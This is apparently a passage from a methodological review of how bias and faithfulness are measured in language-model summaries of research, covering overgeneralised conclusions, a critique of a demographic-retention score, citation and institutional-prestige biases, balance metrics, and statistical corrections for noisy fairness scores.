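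All seven systems produced smoothed conclusions, and the share scoring 3 or more was at least 22% for every system on each of four question sets. On the largest set, it was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for science summaries because it stayed closest to its sources. These results come from a different task, but they are a reason not to rely on that advice for current models.

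The percentages can't be compared with the 2025 ones because they count conclusions, not whole summaries. They also depend on language models at every step. One of those models is assigned to find counter-evidence, which may raise the scores. The score covers every kind of overstatement, so it doesn't show how often the overstatement came from leaving out the limits of the study population.

The audit of trial summaries in *Faithful by Design* reached a similar result with slightly older models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries in total. Their instructions were to use only the trial record. One annotator then rated 51 outputs from 1 to 3 on six dimensions. The worst average was 1.55, for claims that went beyond the record. That figure is rough because it comes from one annotator and few outputs, but the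 gap to the next-worst dimension, factual accuracy (2.29), is large.

None of the six dimensions covers who took part, although the paper says summaries for clinicians should represent the patient selection criteria accurately. The models also received only seven fields from each record, with one for the number of participants but none for age, sex or eligibility. A faithful summary therefore had to leave out the population unless the title or short description mentioned it.

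### How a lost population becomes a fairness problem

The three markers detect broad claims, but not the omission of who was studied. If a trial tested a drug only in men, the summary "The drug lowered blood pressure" would have no marker, even though it omits that no women took part. "The drug lowers blood pressure in men" would have one despite naming the group. Peters and Chin-Yee print nine randomly chosen examples of overgeneralisation, and at least five of them still name the patients studied.

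*meta-pipe* (2026) describes software that drafts systematic reviews and scans the draft for twelve kinds of overclaim. One rule flags claims about a broader population than the one studied, such as a statement about "all patients with cancer" based on a study of one type of breast cancer.

Leaving out who was studied matters for fairness because studies don't cover all groups equally. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee gives the example of experts who generalise "from Western samples to all people". If a summary doesn't describe the sample, people outside it may get a treatment or a policy that nobody tested on people like them. People in the sample can lose out too, because a doctor looking for evidence about older women won't find a rare study of them if the summary calls them only "patients".

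The harm can be unequal even if the model treats every group the same. Suppose a model summarizes 100 trials, 80 with only men and 20 with only women, and leaves out the participants' sex in half of each kind. The gap in retention between men and women is 0, so the model satisfies group fairness. But 40 summaries present results from men as if they applied to everyone, and only 10 do so with results from women, so women are exposed to four times as many untested claims as men. A fairness metric computed on the summaries alone would not detect this, because the imbalance is in the trials.

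*Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how broadly laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic claims.

*ReLay* (2026) uses a newer, direct measure of bias in research summaries. GPT-5.2 judged whether plain-language summaries of research introduced, amplified or validated "biased framing about protected groups", and the score is the share of summaries that did. The judge agreed with the majority of medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries in a sample, compared with 90.9% when it judged whether claims matched the source abstract. The measure would also probably not detect that a summary left out a population, because there would be no framing to judge.

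### The Demographic Salience Score

The age study by Aghaebe and colleagues introduced a measure of whether a summary keeps its population. They call it the Demographic Salience Score. It compares the age terms in a model's summary with those in the abstract of the published review, and combines three quantities:

Retention = review's age terms that the summary keeps / all age terms in the review

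Invention = summary's age terms that match none in the review / all age terms in the summary

Excess length = (length of the summary − limit) / limit, or 0 if the summary is within the limit

Two terms match if they are identical or if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paper gives retention and the penalties the same weight, and the weights then cancel, which leaves

Score = retention − invention − excess length

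averaged over the reviews. A perfect summary scores 1. If the result is negative, the paper prints 0.

For GPT-4.1 Nano on the reviews about children, the score is 0.84 − 0.12 − 0 = 0.72, as printed. For Qwen on the reviews about adults, it is 0.78 − 0.74 − 1.02 = −0.98, which becomes 0. The table shows this calculation for every model under the standard prompt.

| Reviews about | Model | Retention | Invention | Excess length | Recomputed score | Printed score |
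|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Children | Qwen | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Children | Longformer | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adults | Qwen | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.02 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Adults | Longformer | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Older adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
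| Older adults | Qwen | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Older adults | Longformer | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Three of the printed scores can't be reproduced from their components, even allowing for rounding, and this affects the conclusions. The three models are level on older adults in the printed scores, but GPT-4.1 Nano is about 0.1 behind when the scores are recomputed. The paper also reports that Longformer's score for older adults rose from 0.78 to 0.88 when the prompt named the age group. The retention, invention and length figures are identical under both prompts, so the rise is probably a misprint or a calculation error.

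### Problems with the parts of the score

The invention penalty is supposed to be a proportion, so it shouldn't exceed 1. When the prompt named the age group, Qwen's penalty was 1.14 on the reviews about adults and 2.06 on those about children. This may be because the code outline in the paper's appendix divides the number of invented terms by the number of terms in the review, not in the summary. If a summary keeps all 3 of a review's age terms and adds 6 others, the formula gives 6/9 = 0.67, but the code gives 6/3 = 2.

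This also undermines the reason for the length penalty. Aghaebe and colleagues added it because a long summary contains more terms in total, which would dilute the share of invented ones. That dilution doesn't occur with the code's denominator, so the metric penalizes a long summary with many invented terms fully for those terms and then again for its length.

The length penalty can outweigh everything else in the score. In the reviews about children, Qwen kept 97% of the age terms, more than either of the other models, but it also added other groups and wrote too much, and it scored 0 for "demographic salience". Without the length penalty, it would have scored 0.39. Excess length is a fault in an abstract, but it doesn't misrepresent children. A reader who sees the 0 would reasonably assume that Qwen had left out the references to children.

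The paper gives 750 tokens (words or parts of words) as both the maximum output for every model and a guide for the length penalty. If both settings had applied, no summary could have exceeded 750 tokens. But Qwen's average excess of 1.02 means that at least some of its summaries were more than twice that long, so one of the two settings must have differed in practice.

Printing negative scores as 0 removes more information. Qwen's results of −0.56 and −0.98, and its −2.49 on the reviews about children when the prompt named the age group, all appear as 0. Readers can tell them apart only because the paper also gives the negative values in brackets.

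### The review as the answer key

A more basic problem is that the score uses the review's abstract as its reference, so it counts a population as invented if the underlying studies mention it but the abstract doesn't.

For example, Aghaebe and colleagues list "prisoners" as an invented population in a summary of research on helping young adults stop smoking. The term doesn't appear in the review's abstract. But if one of the studies recruited young prisoners, the summary was accurate and more informative than the review. The score can't distinguish this from a fabrication. A fairness metric also ought to discourage models from leaving prisoners out, but here a model could improve its score by doing so.

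The mismatch can also work against a model. One term counted as omitted was a mean age of 73.66 years. The people who wrote the review could read the full studies, but a model that saw only the abstracts could not have reported this figure unless one of them contained it.

Auditors could solve most of this problem by checking the summary against the abstracts the model read, to find anything invented, and separately against the review, to see whether the summary includes what experts considered important.

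Either comparison depends on finding the age terms. Aghaebe and colleagues found 59 of 60 annotations accurate, but high accuracy can coexist with many missed terms. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (2026) used keywords to detect whether abstracts in genetics and related fields reported demographic information. The results agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, but the keywords detected only 12.5% of the cases the annotators found. Most abstracts reported no demographic information, so missing most of the cases hardly lowered the agreement. Some of the missed abstracts only implied the demographics in their description of the population. Age terms may be easier to detect, and Aghaebe and colleagues also used a language model, so their extraction is probably better.

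### Why BERTScore barely moved

BERTScore stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all three models, all three age groups and both prompts, while retention ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. This is probably because BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages over all of them. It can't give more weight to the words that identify whom a treatment is for. If a 250-word summary has five words about age, deleting them affects 2% of the words. Replacing "children" with "adults" may affect the score even less, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

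The paper also reports correlations with the Demographic Salience Score that differ from those calculated from the nine rows of the table above. The reported correlation is 0.92 for BERTScore and −0.99 for FactCC, while the printed scores give about 0.4 and 0.2. The reported figures may come from averages over the three age groups. If so, each correlation is based on only three points, which makes it weak evidence, including for using BERTScore as a substitute for the Demographic Salience Score.

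### Whether adults are the worst-served group

Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that models represent adults least faithfully, but their statistical tests compare the three models within each age group, so they don't establish a difference between age groups. In the reviews about adults, Longformer kept significantly fewer terms than the other two models. Each age group had a different set of only 14 or 15 reviews, so topic or writing style could explain part of the gap between groups. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the gap between adults and children was just 3 percentage points.

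Another plausible explanation is that writers and models drop the word "adult" because it seems obvious, since most readers probably assume that a medical study is about adults unless it says otherwise. "Children" is rarely obvious in the same way. This is an inference, since Aghaebe and colleagues did not investigate the causes. If it is correct, a low retention score for adults partly reflects their position as the default group rather than neglect. The score would then rank adults as the worst treated group, even though the same assumption makes readers least likely to misunderstand a summary about them.

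## Counts of whose research and views are included

A summary can describe every study correctly and still mislead if the model picked an unrepresentative set of studies. Researchers therefore also record whose papers a model selects, how it rates work from different institutions, and how much space it gives each side of a debate.

### Gender in reference lists

In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) gave four models the titles and abstracts of 660 research articles from 22 fields. Each article came with a list of 20, 30 or 48 candidate references, and in most tests the model had to select the ten most relevant. Every candidate came from the article's real reference list, so the article's authors had considered it worth citing. The experiment replaced each candidate's real author names with invented ones, either all male or all female, and rotated them so that every candidate appeared with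 both male and female names.

The score compares how often the model selected papers under each kind of name:

Normalised selection difference = (m − f) / (m + f)

Here m is the share of times the model selected a paper when it appeared under a male name, and f is the same share for female names. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the model selected papers only under male names. The table gives the averages for lists in which one gender was in the majority.

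| Model | Mostly male lists | Mostly female lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.016 | −0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.020 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o favoured men in both kinds of list, while the Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority. These effects are small. GPT-4o's score of 0.031 means that it selected papers about 6% more often under male names, which would rarely change more than one reference in a list of ten. Such a bias could still matter if thousands of researchers used the same tool.

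No model showed a significant difference when a list had equal numbers of men and women. That is odd for GPT-4o, because a simple preference for male names should affect those lists too. The paper doesn't explain this. A prompt telling GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to favour men or the majority reduced the scores only slightly. Hiding the names would work better, as Jiangen He acknowledges, although some uses require them. All four models are now outdated.

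### Why the pool of candidates matters

Suppose women wrote 5 of the 20 papers in a pool, and a model selects 10 papers, including 2 of those 5. Women wrote 20% of the selected papers and 25% of the pool, so the selection under-represents them relative to the pool. But if women wrote 15% of the papers in the whole field, the same selection over-represents them relative to the field. As with equal shares and source shares, the measured bias depends on the reference distribution.

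Using the pool as the reference also hides any bias in the search that produced it. Rotating the names avoids this problem in a test of whether names affect selection, but an audit of a real search tool also has to examine the search.

Jiangen He found larger differences in larger pools and interpreted this as competition amplifying bias, but part of the increase could be arithmetic. Suppose a male name always raises the odds of selection by 10%. If the model selects half of the women's papers, it selects 52.4% of the men's, a rate 5% higher. If it selects only a fifth of the women's papers, it selects 21.6% of the men's, a rate 8% higher. The relative gap grows even though the name has the same effect on the odds.

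Citation counts can reveal a model's preferences only if the model has to leave some papers out. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) let models cite at most 10 of 30 papers, because without a limit they cited nearly all of them.

### The pull of highly cited papers

When a model writes a reference list from memory, it has no pool of papers to choose from. Algaba and colleagues (2025) studied such lists, and Jiangen He reports that the models strongly favoured highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals or conferences. Algaba and colleagues describe this as a heightened version of the bias in human citations. If human reference lists are the baseline, a model that copied people's citation habits exactly would appear unbiased, even if people cite famous papers too much.

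A model's preference for highly cited papers is also hard to interpret, because those papers may be better or may have appeared more often in its training data. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* removed the obvious signs of status by inventing the authors' names, shuffling the years and hiding the citation counts. Every model still concentrated its citations on some papers and excluded others far more than it would have by choosing without preference, while experts in the field showed no comparable effect. The models may have learned which papers people usually cite, or they may all favour text that reads like a citable paper. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, researchers who rely on these models could overlook the same papers.

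*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared human and model citations in the same passages and found that the models' selection bias depended on the purpose of the citation. The models showed less of the human tendency to cite people one is socially close to. They also cited less critically than people did, so a model could cite a paper but omit an objection that a person would have included.

### Institutions in peer review

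A model that screens studies for a review may also judge their quality, and the authors' university could affect its judgement. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10 with its authors' affiliation given as each of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

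The study used two ratings. The hard rating is the whole number that the model prints. The soft rating averages all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each:

Soft rating = Σ r × P(r), summed over r from 1 to 10

Suppose a model gives a paper attributed to MIT a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives the same paper attributed to Gondar chances of 55% and 45%. It prints 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 5.60 and 5.55. The next table shows how often each group of institutions got the higher rating for papers that ICLR had accepted.

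| Model and rating | Higher-ranked institution ahead | Lower-ranked institution ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, soft | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |

Judging by the hard ratings alone, the institution seems to have had little effect on these two models' ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the soft ratings expose a much stronger hidden bias, but this overstates the result for Ministral. Leaving out ties, higher-ranked institutions won 74% of its hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones, so the preference for them is about equally strong and the soft ratings mainly break ties. Even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win in the soft comparisons. The soft ratings do show that a large number of ties is poor evidence of fairness, because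 rounding can produce them.

Some other models' hard ratings differed often enough to affect decisions. Compared with reviews that named no author, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite changed 17% of papers from reject to accept and 10% from accept to reject when they came from a higher-ranked institution. When they came from a lower-ranked one, it changed 10% from reject to accept and 17% from accept to reject. In one review, it wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". The effects of gender were smaller and differed in direction between models.

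Prestige may not explain the whole gap. The authors' names matched the institution's country, so changing MIT to Gondar also replaced an American name with an Ethiopian one. Only the lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam.

### Separating prestige from country

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, varied prestige and country separately. Four small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, scored applicants from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios such as scholarships, research jobs and business loans. The applicants' credentials stayed the same. These were the average scores:

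| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.758 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.525 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.447 |

High prestige added 0.185 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.093 to 0.275), and an American institution added 0.126 (0.037 to 0.218). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country, but the data don't establish that prestige matters more. The difference between the two effects equals UNAM's score minus Framingham State's, which was 0.058, and its interval (−0.072 to 0.186) includes zero.

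The comparison does not fully separate the effect of country from that of prestige. The American advantage was 0.233 points between MIT and UNAM but only 0.020 between the two low-prestige universities. MIT also ranks above UNAM, so some of the apparent country effect may be due to prestige.

Another experiment varied where the applicant had published. Publishing in *Nature* added 1.94 points compared with *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal, while MIT added only 0.34 compared with Guayaquil. The university mattered less for applicants who had published in *Nature* (0.15 points) than for those who had published in the other journal (0.53). The paper discloses that Leyva-Vázquez edits the little-known journal, and the contrast between the two journals is extreme. A journal's standards may also reflect the quality of the work, so not all of this gap is necessarily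 unfair.

These models judged applicants, not studies, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a model would choose papers for a review. But it suggests that a test of research tools should vary the journal as well as the author and university.

### Four measures of balance

Even with a fixed set of sources, a summary can give one side too much space. Most measures of this compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the sources, an approach called proportional representation.

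Suppose 20 people comment on a proposed treatment guideline, 12 in favour and 8 against. The source shares, p, are 0.6 and 0.4. A model's summary has 10 sentences with one opinion each, 7 in favour and 3 against, so the summary shares, q, are 0.7 and 0.3.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, introduced a measure for two opposing views, A and B:

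Second-order statistical parity difference = (p_A − p_B) / 2 − (q_A − q_B) / 2

In the example, the score is (0.6 − 0.4)/2 − (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1. A negative score means that the summary leans towards A, here the people in favour, and a positive score that it leans towards B. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out when scores are averaged over many summaries.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, proposed three more measures, which also work for more than two views:

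- Binary unfair rate: the share of summaries in which some view's share is below τ × p, where τ is a tolerance, usually 0.8. In the example, the threshold for the people against is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Their share is 0.3, so this summary counts as unfair.
- Unfair error rate: the average shortfall per view, where a view's shortfall is p − q, or 0 if the view has at least its share. The shortfalls are 0 and 0.1, so the rate is 0.05.
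- Second-order fairness: the average distance of the shortfalls from their own mean. Both are 0.05 from the mean of 0.05, so the score is 0.05.

For all four metrics, 0 is the best score. They partly duplicate one another. When there are two views whose shares add up to 1, the absolute parity difference equals the total variation distance, and the unfair error rate and second-order fairness are each half that value. Zhang and colleagues added second-order fairness because the other two don't show which view fares worse, but it is a single positive number, so it doesn't show this either.

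The binary unfair rate can also classify a summary as unfair because it is short. Suppose 13 of 20 comments are in favour and 7 are against, and the scorer measures each side's share of the summary by counting sentences. In a four-sentence summary, one sentence against gives that side 25%, below its threshold of 28%. Two sentences against leave the side in favour with 50%, below its threshold of 52%. No four-sentence summary can pass.

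Zhang and colleagues instead matched the words or meaning of each summary to the source texts. On Amazon reviews, 74% of GPT-4's summaries were unfair by the binary measure, and human-written summaries were often unfair too. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that 55% of GPT-4o's summaries of political tweets and product reviews were unfair when it was given a plain prompt. *REFER* and *Less Is More?* (2025), by the same researchers, mistakenly describe this rate as the share of fair summaries.

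### Political balance in news summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 742 news articles about 181 events. Every event had at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. The study used five measures:

- the share of sentences with neutral sentiment
- the gap between the most and least represented political positions
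- the distance between the political shares of the sources and the summary
- the share of the named people, places and organisations that the summary keeps
- the change in sentiment towards the most frequent names

The gap between the most and least represented positions averaged 48 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. When the sources were evenly divided among left, centre and right, the centre received only 4% to 22% of the summary instead of a third. Most models gave the right the largest share, up to 66% for the largest Gemma model, but the smallest Qwen model gave 54% to the left.

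The scoring could explain part of this. The sources' labels came from ratings of the publishers, while a classifier labelled the summaries. If the classifier rarely labels anything as centrist, even a perfectly accurate summary would appear polarised.

Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best overall balance, but the ranking depends on the measure. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version had the smallest gap between positions but matched the source shares worst. The researchers attribute such conflicts to a trade-off between equal and proportional representation. However, 75 of the 181 events had exactly three articles, one from each position, so equal and proportional representation are identical for those events. Some of the conflict must therefore come from the scoring, which classified separate sentences for one measure and the whole summary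 for the other.

The study also tested four prompts meant to reduce bias. A prompt with detailed guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. But with the prompts, summaries from all three families included fewer names, and the sentiment towards those names hardly changed. A prompt can therefore improve the political shares while leaving out more of the people involved.

A summary can match the shares exactly and still have slanted wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but didn't test how often it matters. Suppose one summary of the comments on the guideline reads, "Supporters showed that the treatment works, while opponents complained about the cost," and another reads, "Supporters claimed that the treatment works, while opponents exposed the cost." Both of these invented summaries give each side half the space, but they favour opposite sides. A sentiment classifier might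 detect "complained", but "showed" and "claimed" differ in how far they endorse a statement, not in how positive they are. Huang and colleagues recommend using their measures for large-scale screening and adding human evaluation where needed.

### When proportional inclusion is the wrong target

Proportional representation makes sense for public comments if each person's opinion should count equally. It makes less sense for studies, because some provide much stronger evidence than others.

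Suppose ten trials test a drug. Six have 50 patients each and find a benefit, and four have 1,000 patients each and find none. The trials that find a benefit make up 60% of the studies but only 7% of the patients (300 of 4,300). If the metric counts studies, a summary that gives 60% of its space to the benefit has an unfair error rate of 0. A summary that gives it 7% scores (0.60 − 0.07)/2 = 0.265 and counts as unfair, although it represents the evidence better if the trials are otherwise comparable. Counting studies also gives extra weight to a team that publishes the same data in several papers.

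Zhang and colleagues' framework lets users replace the source shares with any target, so a reviewer could set the target to 7% and 93%. But the weight of evidence depends on more than the number of patients. A large trial with a badly chosen comparison group can be less informative than a small, careful one, so somebody has to assess the methods before computing the score. A summary could also meet the target, giving the large trials 93% of its text, and still conclude that the drug works.

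Weighting can also bring back the biases that the earlier experiments measured. If a model treats a famous university or journal as a sign of quality, it will give less weight to good studies from elsewhere, and a balance score based on its weights won't show the bias. Assessors can reduce the risk by rating the methods without seeing the authors, institutions or journal.

Even a well-chosen weight shouldn't decide everything a summary includes. If one of the small trials was the only one to enrol pregnant women, a summary that gave it space in proportion to its 50 patients could easily leave it out. The trial would have little effect on the overall estimate, but a doctor treating a pregnant woman would need to know about it.

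## How reliable the scorers, prompts and samples are

A gap between groups can come from the model, but also from the classifier that labelled the outputs, the wording of the prompts or a small sample. Researchers have tested these other three sources, and each can produce gaps as large as some in published results.

### Scorers that react to the group itself

The simplest test of a scorer is to run it on sentences that ought to get the same score. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences built from templates. Sentences from one template express the same emotion and differ only in a name or a word such as "son" or "daughter". No language model wrote them, so a gap between groups must come from the scorer.

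The sentiment classifier rated sentences about women roughly 0.04 higher than sentences about men, and sentences with European names roughly 0.03 higher than those with African-American names. These gaps, 0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations, are small but statistically significant. The gaps in regard scores were about 0.02, or 0.09 and 0.08 standard deviations. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, showed no reliable gap, although the sentences contained little toxicity for it to detect.

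Gender polarity, a measure of how masculine or feminine the wording is, differed most between the groups. This is to be expected, since the measure should change when "son" becomes "daughter", yet the survey calls it the strongest bias of the four. For another dataset, Winogender, the survey itself says that the polarity gap reflects only the change of pronoun. The skew in sentiment is more worrying because the emotion in the sentences did not change.

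A skewed scorer changes the result of a comparison by simple addition:

Measured gap = real gap + scorer's skew

Suppose a classifier adds 0.04 to the sentiment score of every text about a woman. If a model's summaries of men and women have the same tone, the measured gap is 0.04, and the model appears to favour women. If its summaries of women are 0.04 more negative, the measured gap is 0, and the model appears fair. A substitution test doesn't prevent these errors, because the two summaries still contain different names and pronouns.

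Rickman's care-note study shows why the size of the skew matters. One classifier rated Gemma's summaries about women 0.042 higher than those about men, about the same as the skew in the survey. Rickman had already checked the classifiers on the paired notes and dropped the one that failed, which makes the result more credible.

Subtracting a known skew works only if the skew is constant, and it probably isn't. The survey also reports scores for the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs. In pairs about social class, VADER, the default sentiment classifier in LangFair, rated the stereotyped sentence 0.43 lower on average, apparently because its word list rates "poor" as negative. In pairs about physical appearance, the stereotyped sentence scored 0.236 higher for toxicity, because words such as "obese" raise the scores given by Perspective, the toxicity classifier. A summary of an obesity trial has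 to use that word, so a toxicity classifier could penalise it for describing the patients correctly.

The ranking of the scorers also changes with the text. On RedditBias, a collection of real Reddit comments, toxicity scores differed most between groups and regard scores hardly differed. The survey treats these gaps as a fault of the scorers, but they are weaker evidence than the results on matched sentences, because people may really have written nastier comments about some groups. The regard scores could be similar because the classifier is fair or because it misses subtle insults.

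### How much the question matters

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested the effect of the prompt by keeping the stereotypes fixed and varying the question. They took 200 stereotyped statements, 20 in each of ten categories such as age, disability and religion. They put each statement into 401 templates that varied the task, the role given to the model, the perspective, the emotional tone and the wording. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 641,600 responses in total.

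In one part of the study, models answered five questions about whether they agreed with a given statement. The questions differed only in wording, and the model had to choose between two answers each time. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once.

Some of those answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. When Gan and colleagues asked an identical question three times, 6.3% of the answers changed, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. When they worded the question three different ways, 10.5% changed. Wording therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points of the instability (95% confidence interval 1 to 7.5), which is less than half of the total.

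The overall share of stereotyped answers also varied across the five wordings, by 5 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 14 for Llama 3 70B. The models' ranking was more stable. The same model came first under every wording, and most changes in rank were among models in the middle.

Changing the task had a larger effect on the ranking. Gan and colleagues rewrote the same 200 stereotypes in the style of four benchmarks, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, and tested eight models. In 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another. Five of these reversals were too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rewritten items only imitated the benchmarks, and people who checked 200 of the 800 found critical faults in 17. All nine reversals remained after the faulty items were left out.

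Gan and colleagues also compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, using the average over 360 templates as the target. When all 200 responses used one template, the score missed the target by 10.6 percentage points on average and put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. When the responses came from randomly chosen combinations of statement and template, the error fell to 1.9 points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs to 4.8%. The target is only an average over the templates that the researchers chose, so it isn't a model's true level of bias. Even so, the results clearly favor spreading 200 responses over many prompts.

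These experiments measured agreement with stereotypes, so their percentages don't apply to summaries. But the age study gives a reason to expect a similar problem there, because a note about the population made one model keep more of the age terms and another keep fewer.

### Why noise looks like bias

Even a perfectly balanced model gets a neutrality score above 0 by chance, because random surpluses of men and of women both raise the average absolute gap.

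The size of this effect follows from the normal approximation. Let n be the number of texts about an occupation, m the male share and f the female share. For a balanced model, m has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Since f = 1 − m, the gap m − f equals 2m − 1, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The average absolute value of a normal variable with a mean of 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Therefore

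Expected neutrality of a balanced model ≈ 0.80 / √n

With 30 texts per occupation, the error is 0.146 (the exact binomial figure is 0.144). With 64, it is 0.10. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many, and reducing it to 0.02 would take about 1,600 texts per occupation.

Adding occupations doesn't move a balanced model's score towards 0. With 40 occupations and 30 texts for each, the score would fall between about 0.11 and 0.18 in 95% of experiments. More occupations would only narrow that range around 0.14, so a researcher could easily mistake the result for a precise measurement of a real bias.

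The error can also make one model look more biased than another because it leaves gender open more often. Lum and colleagues dropped stories without gendered pronouns before computing neutrality. Suppose two balanced models each write 30 stories per occupation, and one of them avoids gendered pronouns in half of its stories. Only 15 of its stories per occupation count, so its expected score is about 0.21, while the other model's is about 0.14.

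Subtracting 0.14 from every score would be wrong, because chance adds much less when the real gap is large. If a model makes 90% of engineers male, almost any sample of 30 will have a male majority, and the errors in both directions cancel. It is better to correct the square of the gap, where the contribution of chance is known. With d = m − f,

Corrected squared gap = (n × d² − 1) / (n − 1)

The corrected square equals the true squared gap on average. Suppose 30 stories about each of three occupations include 18, 15 and 12 male texts. The gaps between the male and female shares are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so neutrality, the average size of the gaps, is 0.13. The corrected squares are 0.007, −0.034 and 0.007. Their average is slightly below 0, so these data are no evidence of imbalance. For an occupation with 27 male texts out of 30, the corrected square is 0.63, and its square root is 0.79, close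 to the observed gap of 0.8.

Researchers have to keep negative squares until after averaging, because replacing each one with 0 first would bring the bias back. Another option is to simulate a balanced model with the same number of texts per occupation and check whether the real score is higher than nearly all of the simulated ones. This is easier to explain but tests only whether there is any imbalance, not how large it is.

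The same problem affects most ways of comparing several groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows with proofs and simulations that common summaries of group differences, such as the gap between the best and worst group, are too high on average. Suppose a model keeps the patients' age in 80% of its summaries for every age group, and an auditor checks 50 summaries per group. The expected gap between the best and worst group is about 6 percentage points with two groups, 12 with four and 17 with ten. An auditor who examines more groups, which is otherwise good practice, will on average find a larger gap even if the model treats them all alike.

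For the variance between groups, the excess is exactly the average sampling variance, so one can subtract it:

Corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance of the groups' scores

In the example, each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The expected observed variance is also 0.0032, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0. The *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to a 1954 method for combining studies and follows the convention of replacing a negative final result with 0. This makes the figure easier to read but biases it slightly upward.

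Chance error in a sample inflates the squared gap between groups, and a confidence interval doesn't necessarily reveal this. Researchers often compute the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own data and recalculating the score. Each new sample keeps the chance error in the original data and adds more from the redrawing. If a model has no real gap between groups, this roughly doubles the excess, and the interval can lie entirely above 0. Lum, Zhang and Bower therefore subtract the excess that both errors add. On a dataset about income, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

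Leaving out small groups would also reduce the noise, but those are often the groups that a fairness audit is meant to protect. It seems better to report a wide interval for them.

### Language models as judges

Word lists and small classifiers can't recognise most stereotypes in a long text, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge. How well this works depends on the task. Gan and colleagues had three models label whether an explanation endorsed a stereotype. On a sample of 79 deliberately difficult explanations, the majority label agreed with the final human label 75.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.3% when all three models gave the same label, but requiring a unanimous label excludes the explanations on which the models differ.

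Agreement between a model judge and human raters can also vary with the type of bias. In OpenAI's 2024 study of ChatGPT users' names, a language model compared answers to the same request under different names and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. The figures on race are therefore less reliable, and a comparison between the race and gender figures partly reflects differences in the judge's accuracy.

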